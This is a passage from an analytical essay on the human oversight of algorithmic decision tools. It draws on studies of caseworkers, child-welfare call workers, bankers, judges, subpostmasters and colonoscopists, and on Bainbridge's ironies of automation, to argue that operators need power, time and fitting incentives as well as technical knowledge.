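
In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. To do this effectively, they argue, a person overseeing a system needs four things at once.

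| Condition | What the operator needs | How a caseworker could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that makes a real difference | Her corrections go to an inbox that nobody reads |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what she can do about it | She thinks 90% of flags are correct |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | She is too exhausted to concentrate |
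| Fitting intentions | The wish to do the job properly | She wants the bonus for confirming fraud |

Literacy in the narrow sense, understanding algorithms and data, contributes only to epistemic access and supplies only part of it. Sterz and colleagues also include knowing how one can intervene and what would happen next, and in some cases knowing about social or cultural norms. The caseworker also needs facts about the claim, such as why the claimant moved house, and has to take the time to ask.

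Sterz and colleagues think broader training could support all four conditions, for instance by teaching people to notice when their attention is slipping. But training cannot repair a broken stop button or make a manager read a correction. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options" because they only seem to let the operator influence the system.

Experts can achieve little without power, as happened when the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society's members knew far more statistics than any operator's course could teach. According to EDPS, the Society offered to help review the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's own external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator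 applied the algorithm.

Self-control can also fail completely. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car's driving, was watching a television show on her phone. Knowing how the car's sensors worked would not have helped her while she was looking at her phone. American accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to ensure that its drivers paid attention.

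The four conditions come from philosophical and legal argument and earlier research, and terms such as "sufficient" knowledge are deliberately vague so that they can fit many jobs. Some experimental evidence suggests that the conditions affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable when they had no meaningful choice about what to do, and they saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. Operators who lack power may therefore tell their employer that they don't know enough, and the employer may give them training when they need more authority.

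Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, an employer who gives an operator no real chance to change a result can't fairly blame her for it.

### A warning about discrimination

Employers can inform operators cheaply by warning them about a system's faults. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that tested such a warning on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The experiment was carried out for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

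The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan, invested it at a profit and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

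The HR professionals then chose whom to hire for the sums, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. Each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 participants to decide alone, 474 to receive recommendations from the fair AI and 477 to receive them from the generic AI. Each participant's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The researchers told people with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the others that relying on the fair AI would ensure that they did not discriminate. The screen also showed how the AI graded each characteristic, so a participant could see a man getting a better grade for being a man. Few operators see so clearly how a system reaches its results, and these participants were free to reject any recommendation.

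Participants followed the generic AI just as much as the fair one, but neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This weak influence still affected who got the job or the loan. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), found that this reversal was clearest among male participants. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italian applicants. This effect was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. The fair AI did not remove the German participants' bias against Italians.

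Participants had a financial reason to follow the AI, especially the discriminatory one, and the payment scheme did not reward fairness. Bankers with the discriminatory "generic" AI chose applicants who had repaid an average of 110 points for every 100 lent, while the applicants it recommended had repaid 120. With the fair AI, the figures were 107 and 115. These comparisons probably overstate the AI's advantage, because the researchers had trained it on the same 528 applicants.

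Knowledge of bias may still be useful, because the experiment tested a warning, like those that have done badly in other studies, rather than a course with practice and feedback. Participants rated the two AIs as equally fair even though the researchers had told them otherwise, so many may not have taken in or believed the warning. The researchers also didn't train anyone to counter the bias. The screen showed the grades separately, so a trained participant could have ignored those for gender and nationality and compared the rest.

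### Whose interests does the operator serve?

The participants in the main experiment had no employer instructing them. To learn more about their ordinary work, the researchers interviewed 13 of them, all volunteers. The interviewees generally saw their role as representing their employer's perspective. One German finance professional asked whose perspective to take and then said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The interviewees did not express a willingness to challenge their organisation's guidelines.

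The researchers didn't count how many interviewees felt this way, and 13 volunteers can't represent all 1,411 participants. But an example from Sterz and colleagues helps explain the attitude. An HR manager has to prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates to interview. If she can correct unfair results only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper, she can't do both well. Learning that the software is biased makes her aware of the conflict, but someone with more authority has to resolve it.

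Most interviewees didn't know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI. They wanted clearer guidance about when to override a recommendation. Some also wanted fuller explanations of the AI's grades, so the requests support both the technical and socio-technical views. An employer could provide the guidance fairly easily, for example by stating in writing that recruiters may reject a recommendation that depends on an applicant's gender and that doing so won't count against them.

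EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's short summary of the research, also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment supports this, because participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. People who can't tell how much they rely on a system are unlikely to correct themselves unless someone shows them their own decisions.

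### The Polish counsellors again

Polish job-centre counsellors changed only 0.58% of the profiles their software proposed, even though many of them knew how to change one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures showing that 49.3% of the counsellors had done so at least once. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. At the 0.58% rate, a counsellor who profiled all of them once would have changed one or two results.

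Counsellors had little time for interviews from the start, and later had even less. In one understaffed office, an interview took about seven minutes, and 60 to 70 people went through the process each day. By 2015, 69% of interviews nationally lasted no more than four minutes. A counsellor who spent two minutes typing a reason for changing a profile would have used half of a four-minute interview. Many counsellors also worked in open-plan or shared offices, where an unemployed person might not want to mention an illness or a criminal record.

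The Polish rule required counsellors to give a reason only when they disagreed with the software, which made disagreeing more work than agreeing. Sterz and colleagues expect such requirements to have mixed effects. Having to explain a decision can make people more attentive, but people who must file a report whenever they override a system may avoid overriding it when they can't think of a good explanation. To encourage careful decisions, the ministry could have asked for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those where the counsellor accepted the profile.

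The ministry had also given counsellors the power to override mainly to deal with dishonest clients. Its guidance presented unemployed people as likely to give false answers to get services they weren't entitled to, and advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers from them. The ministry's advice about clients whose attitude didn't match their answers was therefore more about dishonesty than mistakes in the software.

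Some counsellors used their discretion against their clients. They made sure that homeless clients, whatever their score, ended up in the third profile, which offered hardly any help. An operator with more time and authority may therefore produce worse results unless she also understands whom the check is meant to protect.

### Robodebt and the volume of notices

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage. Between 2016 and 2019 it checked the income welfare recipients had reported against their tax records, and sent many of them demands for repayment. The scheme often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and then lost the job would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when they had truthfully reported earning nothing.

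A clerk with no understanding of machine learning could have found the mistake in that calculation by looking at the person's payslips. EDPS reports that staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review. Internal policies and performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

EDPS considers this a failure of intentions, because staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system but were working towards the wrong goal. That may be true of some of them, but a clerk who wanted to protect claimants and had to issue a fixed number of notices a day had good intentions and too little time. EDPS recommends ethical training, clear roles and a culture of accountability, but ethical training would do very little for that clerk if the daily target stayed the same.

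Even careful checking of individual notices might not have been enough. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been unlawful. A reviewer who only confirmed that the software had averaged the income correctly would therefore have approved an unlawful debt. To object properly, she would have had to question the rule itself, which only people well above her could change.

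### How a target sets the depth of a review

The benefits office from the earlier example has 6,700 flagged claims to review. Suppose it has five reviewers who each work eight hours a day.

| | Target of 40 cases a day each | 45 minutes for every case |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 12 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Cases the team completes per day | 200 | About 53 |
| Working days to clear the queue | About 34 | About 126 |

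The office would need 19 reviewers to give every claim 45 minutes and finish in 34 working days. If it keeps five reviewers and insists on that deadline, it is in effect limiting each review to 12 minutes.

Suppose a full check takes 10 minutes to read the file, 20 to phone the claimant and 15 to compare documents. A reviewer with 12 minutes can read the file and do almost nothing else. Even a reviewer with expert knowledge of statistics would have to skip the phone call, just as a new recruit would, and so miss a conversation in which they might have learned that the claimant kept changing address because she had left a violent partner.

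Technical knowledge does help people decide what to check when time is short. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI system, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about selective approaches, such as focusing on borderline grades or using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for undeserved points. The workshops didn't establish which approach caught the most errors.

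In the benefits office, an experienced reviewer might safely settle half of the flagged claims in five minutes each. If the others still took 45 minutes, the team would finish in about 70 working days instead of 126. This large saving is a good argument for training, but 70 days is still twice the target.

Even perfect knowledge might not be enough. Suppose a reviewer can tell at a glance whether a claim is honest. Confirming a flag takes her five minutes, but clearing one takes 20 because she has to write a justification. On an average day, about 29 of her 40 claims are honest. Clearing those and confirming the other 11 would take nearly 11 hours. In an eight-hour day she can clear at most 18 and still meet the target, so she has to leave about 11 people flagged as suspected fraudsters even though she knows they are honest.

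The office could solve this problem without teaching her anything, by requiring the long justification for confirming a flag rather than for clearing one. She could then handle all 40 claims correctly in about six hours. With less perfect reviewers, though, the new form would make the opposite mistake easier, because a tired reviewer would be tempted to clear false claims to avoid the paperwork.

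Slow reviews also harm people. If the office withholds payment until somebody has reviewed a claim, 4,900 honest claimants wait in the queue. The last of them would wait about seven weeks under the target and about six months if every case took 45 minutes. A manager can therefore have a decent reason for setting a demanding target. The office could reduce the harm by paying claimants while it checks, but would then have to recover money from people whose claims turned out to be false.

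### Can better-informed staff change the target?

Defenders of the technical view could reply that targets can be changed, and that staff who understand a system are better able to argue for changing them. This is plausible. A manager can easily ignore a caseworker who says everyone is too busy. If she can show that the target forces each reviewer to leave about 11 honest people flagged every day, he has evidence to take to his own boss. To make that argument, she needs error rates and some idea of who set the target and why.

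The nearest thing to a test comes from Poland. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. The government eventually abandoned it, so the staff's views may have had some influence.

Campaigners and judges objected to the system as well as the staff, and many unemployed people challenged their results through administrative law. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in law what data the software could use. The ministry had refused to disclose the scoring rules until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. It is unclear from this history whether the staff's complaints would have ended the system without the legal pressure, and there is no evidence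 here that training had made the staff more persuasive.

The interviews with HR and banking professionals make the reply look weaker. People who see their job as representing their employer may learn a lot about a biased system and still never raise the subject. Others may complain and find, as the Royal Statistical Society did with Ofqual, that the organisation doesn't want their help.

Informed staff probably have the best chance of improving a system when managers have to collect their objections and respond to them. Polish counsellors saw the record of their overrides mainly as a way for the ministry to check up on them, but it could also have shown the ministry where the questionnaire was failing. If dozens of counsellors had felt safe enough to write that a client was homeless and the questionnaire had no box for it, the ministry could have added one.

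## What do frontline staff know that the system's documentation leaves out?

Staff who answer the phone regularly learn facts about a case that a risk score's documentation could not include, such as that the father named in a file is in prison, or that two parents who keep reporting each other are fighting over custody. Field research shows that staff can use this knowledge to correct a system's mistakes, but also that their discretion sometimes adds errors and bias.

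### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best-studied case is the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker gathers information and recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, both have also had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to predict outcomes such as whether a child will enter foster care within two years. The tool gives each family a score from 1 to 20. For the highest foster-care scores, investigation is the default and only a supervisor can waive it.

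For about the first year and a half, some of the scores were wrong, mainly because a fault made the database return zeros for some of the inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones in 11,802 referrals where the decision was left to staff. The errors gave researchers a rare chance to study how staff respond to wrong scores, since it would be unethical to show them wrong scores deliberately in real abuse cases.

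| What staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| Any "mandatory" investigation flag | 66% |
| "Mandatory" flag shown by mistake | 57% |

When a family's correct score would have triggered a mandatory flag, staff investigated at about the same rate whatever score the system displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The home visits supported their choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

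Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken mandatory flag, and there was little sign that they corrected overestimates below the top scores. This may have been deliberate caution, since a missed case of abuse is usually worse than an unnecessary visit.

Staff could do this partly because they still had the phone call and the original records, where they could read a family history that the faulty software had counted as zero. Many had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. Staff had formed a view of the family from other evidence, and it differed from the score, but they probably didn't know the software was faulty. They knew about the case, which is separate from knowing how a system works or how often it fails.

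### The gap between Black and white children

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined whether staff in the same office made racial disparities larger or smaller. It compared actual decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every family with a score of 15 or more. The paper reported a gap between Black and white children of 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 points for staff using the tool. The county then supplied better data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations.

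| Corrected figures | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap hardly changed when the tool was introduced, so staff mostly prevented the tool from widening an existing disparity. The comparison depends somewhat on the cut-off, because in the original data a cut-off of 15 produced a larger gap than almost any other between 10 and 20. Relying on the tool alone would also have led to more investigations of families of both races. But the disparity would still have been larger in relative terms, with Black children 36% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 16% when staff decided.

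A smaller gap would be a poor result if it left more children in danger, and the data can't show whether it did. In the first analysis the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the staff, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better. An investigation can affect whether a child later enters foster care or someone reports the family again, so nobody knows what would have happened in cases where the tool alone would have decided differently from staff. Staff also cared most about a child's immediate safety, whereas the tool predicted events over two years.

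To find out how staff had narrowed the racial gap, the researchers observed and interviewed 13 of them in 2021. One caseworker wanted to close a referral with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody and there was no point in investigating the home. Six caseworkers and three supervisors thought the tool gave excessive scores to families with long records of using public services. A family that pays for a private therapist leaves no such record. Black families in the county tend to have more contact with public services, so correcting for these records would reduce the gap even if staff never considered race.

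Five caseworkers did consider it, mainly as a reason to ask who gets reported and why. One pointed to a white fifteen-year-old who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had never reported the family. These accounts plausibly explain the pattern, but the interviews took place three years after the last decisions in the data.

### Guessing how the tool works

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) is based on the same visits. Most staff knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used, even after years of using it daily. The county had published its documentation online but told staff little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

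Staff therefore taught themselves by betting on what a score would be before running the tool, and sometimes by running it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They correctly worked out that earlier reports and younger children tended to raise the score. Extra parents or alleged perpetrators also raised it and extra children lowered it, but staff believed that the more people a report included, the higher the score. One call worker told the researchers that the allegations made no difference, but the score rose after the worker added two new ones.

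Keeping the model secret didn't fully prevent workers from adjusting their inputs to influence the score. One participant who thought the type of allegation mattered tried not to "go super crazy on allegations" when filling in the form, to avoid raising the score unfairly. The county could have discouraged this by explaining how the tool used each entry.

Several staff said they would make better use of the score if they understood it. They may be right, but staff had compensated strikingly well for wrong scores while knowing so little about how the system worked. A better reason to tell them more is that they could then help find faults. Some supervisors and call workers had stopped commenting on suspicious scores because the replies usually explained why the score was right. Some also followed scores they disagreed with because managers monitored how often they overrode the mandatory flags.

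### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies can't establish whether staff make better decisions with a score than without one. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. The teams deciding whether to investigate could see a similar score, from 1 to 20, for a randomly chosen half of the families. About 170 staff took part, usually in teams of five.

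The score summarised a family's past contact with child protection but ignored the new allegation. Staff knew this, and the team read the allegation aloud before looking at the score. Before the trial, staff had practised on examples that showed why they shouldn't rely on the score alone. For instance, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score.

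Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. That reduction was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, but the improvement in a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit just was. The score was temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children who should have had one. These children provide a further check, and they did no better than the comparison group.

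Staff investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they didn't get these results by following the score. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They estimate that the teams did better than the tool would have done alone.

The trial also found a bias in the staff's judgement. Without the score, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but when they had the score, the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, seeing the score seems to have reduced the staff's bias, whereas in Allegheny it was the staff who limited the tool's influence.

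### Radiologists and bank advisers

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf followed managers at a large American hospital evaluating five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy, but none met expectations when the hospital tried it. The developers had measured accuracy by comparing the tools' answers with qualified experts' labels for each case. A label records the expert's conclusion but not how uncertain it was, or what a doctor would normally do about the uncertainty, such as looking at earlier scans.

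*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), by the same researchers, examines radiologists in three departments. The AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first impressions and came without explanations. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly investigated these disagreements and used the AI's results in their diagnoses. Radiologists in the other two departments mostly left the results out. Expertise gives radiologists grounds to reject bad advice, but they can also use it to dismiss good advice without investigating it.

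Bank staff also know how to get around a rule that doesn't fit the case. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how German banks assess loans with a traffic-light system. Green usually means approval and red rejection, while yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. Most of these systems use fixed rules. One adviser recalled that he would never have thought the bank could offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, whose income has temporarily fallen. A colleague told him to have the application processed manually.

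The adviser didn't need to know how the bank calculated its scores, only that an exception was possible, and he learned that because he asked. Applicants may be refused simply because their adviser doesn't ask.

HIIG also found that some staff didn't know whether their system used fixed rules or AI. The institute warns that such staff may accept the system's recommendations uncritically or doubt them too much, and it recommends technical training. This supports the view that operators need technical understanding, although the evidence comes from interviews and nobody measured whether better-informed staff made better loans.

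### When the users were right: the Post Office

British subpostmasters ran local post offices. They were usually self-employed and had to make up any missing money. From 1999 they used Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. Many reported that it showed shortfalls they couldn't explain. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him and won in 2007, and the legal costs bankrupted him.

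Courts convicted hundreds of other subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes how some went to prison, others lost their homes or families, and several killed themselves. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate.

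The subpostmasters couldn't inspect the code, but they knew what they had sold and how much cash was in the till, so they could tell that something was wrong, though not what. The Post Office had a reason not to accept every complaint at face value, because a dishonest subpostmaster would also have blamed the computer. That uncertainty was a reason to investigate the software, and the Post Office could have done so because Fujitsu kept records of known errors. Someone who compared these records with the helpline calls could have seen that branches all over the country were reporting similar problems. Individual subpostmasters couldn't see this, and many thought they were the only ones affected.

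The government still tracks the inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard, which it last updated in October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) page. The benefits department had separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that it was still delaying its reviews of those cases.

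### Police officers and judges

Staff also resist software for reasons unrelated to the case in front of them. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin drew on fieldwork in a big-city American police department and a criminal court. Police and legal professionals feared that predictive software would devalue their skills and help managers watch them. Some put off using it, and some obscured the data that went into it. Brayne and Christin concluded that the software had moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone accountable. The Polish counsellors who chose a questionnaire answer to get a particular profile did something similar. A worker may do this to protect a client or to hide from a supervisor, and the records don't show which.

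Open discretion can also do harm. Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges receive a risk score and a recommendation about whether to release a defendant without money bail. According to Cheng and colleagues, Albright's results suggest that judges' decisions were more racially unequal with the tool than before it, and more unequal than the recommendations alone would have produced.

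De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise two reasons: judges were more likely to override a low or moderate risk rating when the defendant was Black, and judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. The second effect could widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants identically, because white defendants would more often appear before judges who followed the tool's advice to release them. Training individual judges to recognise their own prejudices wouldn't remove this effect.

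In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. This leniency is an error if the only goal is to prevent crime, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so the judges may have understood the risk and decided that something else mattered more. Training on risk scores won't resolve a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing, so a government that wants judges to decide differently has to argue about that purpose.

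Green (2022) concludes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that most research suggests people can't reliably oversee algorithms. The way Allegheny's call workers handled wrong scores is an exception that needs explaining, since judges also had discretion and information the software didn't have.

### Telling local knowledge from prejudice

Extra information about the case, feedback on what happened afterwards, and review of overrides help distinguish useful overrides from harmful ones. The research supports each to some degree, but no study here has tested all three together.

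Extra information is useful when it is specific. A colleague can check a statement like "The father is in prison and has no contact with the child", and it would lower the risk for any family. Neither is true of "I know this sort of family". Staff don't always make this distinction. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they blamed its lack of context or its emphasis on the past, and they seldom changed their decision. The criticism is often fair, but it could be used to justify any override because every score lacks some context, so a supervisor should ask which missing fact matters in this case.

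Feedback is hard to get because staff often see results from only one of the options they choose between. A call worker who closes a referral may hear no more about the family, and a judge who keeps someone in jail can't find out whether that person would have come back for trial. Experience may therefore make staff more confident without improving their judgement. The Colorado researchers partly avoided this problem by using hospital records, which covered children whether or not anyone had investigated their cases. An agency could give its own teams similar figures every year, but it would need to report them for groups of cases because a single child's injury proves little about the decision.

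Reviewing overrides means checking whether they were right and whom they affected. Allegheny's managers counted them, but with only a count, managers can do no more than tell staff to override less often. A researcher revealed Kentucky's problem by comparing how judges treated Black and white defendants with the same risk rating. An employer can make a similar comparison from its own records, and has good reason to, because the HR and banking professionals in the European experiment had their own preferences before any software advised them.

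Suppose the benefits caseworker overrides 200 fraud flags and clears 100 employees and 100 self-employed people. An independent reviewer later finds that 10 of the employees' claims were false, but only 2 of the self-employed people's. Her decisions about the self-employed look more accurate, but she may have demanded stronger proof from them and left more honest claimants under suspicion. The numbers alone don't prove this, because claims from self-employed people might be easier to check. The reviewer should therefore also read the files of people she didn't clear. If she accepted a payslip from an employee but wrote "seemed evasive" about a self-employed claimant with equally good invoices, the difference in treatment shows prejudice.

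## What have aviation, nuclear power and air defence learned about training operators?

Airline pilots and reactor operators need a licence and have to keep passing tests, and missile crews drill under detailed military rules, whereas call workers and loan advisers mostly learn about their software on the job. After a serious accident in aviation, nuclear power or air defence, investigators usually reconstruct what each person knew and did. Their findings help test both views of operator literacy, although accidents are rare and seldom have a single cause.

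### Why automation can make the operator's job harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why a highly automated plant can depend more on its operators than a manual one. Most of her examples are industrial plants where a computer controls a continuous process and a person has to step in if it fails.

She argues that a designer who thinks people are slow and unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operator's remaining work is mostly to watch the automatic system and take over in an emergency.

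Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots again. Someone who has only watched a screen for years may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether strange readings come from the fault or from her own corrections. She also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

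Diagnosing a fault has similar problems. People recall knowledge faster when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge expected operators taught theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, to understand and remember little of it. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manual plants, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no time to do so.

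Even highly motivated people can't closely watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no reliable way to check those decisions as they happen.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to focus on general strategies rather than specific responses. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) develops this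 point, arguing that engineers treat variation in how people work as a problem, although few procedures or automated systems would succeed if people didn't adapt. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Do skills really fade?

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. De-Arteaga and colleagues left open a similar question about the Allegheny call workers, many of whom had learned the job before they had the scoring tool.

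Aviation's best-known example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew put the plane into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a concern after the crash that automation had eroded pilots' skills. But the crew also faced so many alerts that it was very hard to recognise what was happening. We can't tell from one accident how much eroded skills and the alerts each contributed.

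A study in medicine comes closer to measuring whether operators lose skill after working with automation. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

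The patients differed between the two periods, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had recorded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The doctors were also busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI are included. Tired or hurried doctors would miss more growths with or without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

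*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial with a different design. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

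| | Poland, 19 experienced doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | Not part of the main comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later, without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. A temporary effect would fit a change of habit, such as searching the screen less actively, better than a loss of skill. Three months also seems too short to lose much of what someone had learned in 28 years.

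However, the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a real loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a decline, and some of them did very few examinations in the last period.

Learning with AI does not necessarily produce weaker doctors either. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who started with AI later did better on measures of quality, though the study covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling other than the Polish study. Bainbridge's argument is plausible, but nobody yet knows how fast this kind of judgement fades or how much practice would preserve it.

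### What the operators at Three Mile Island didn't know

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

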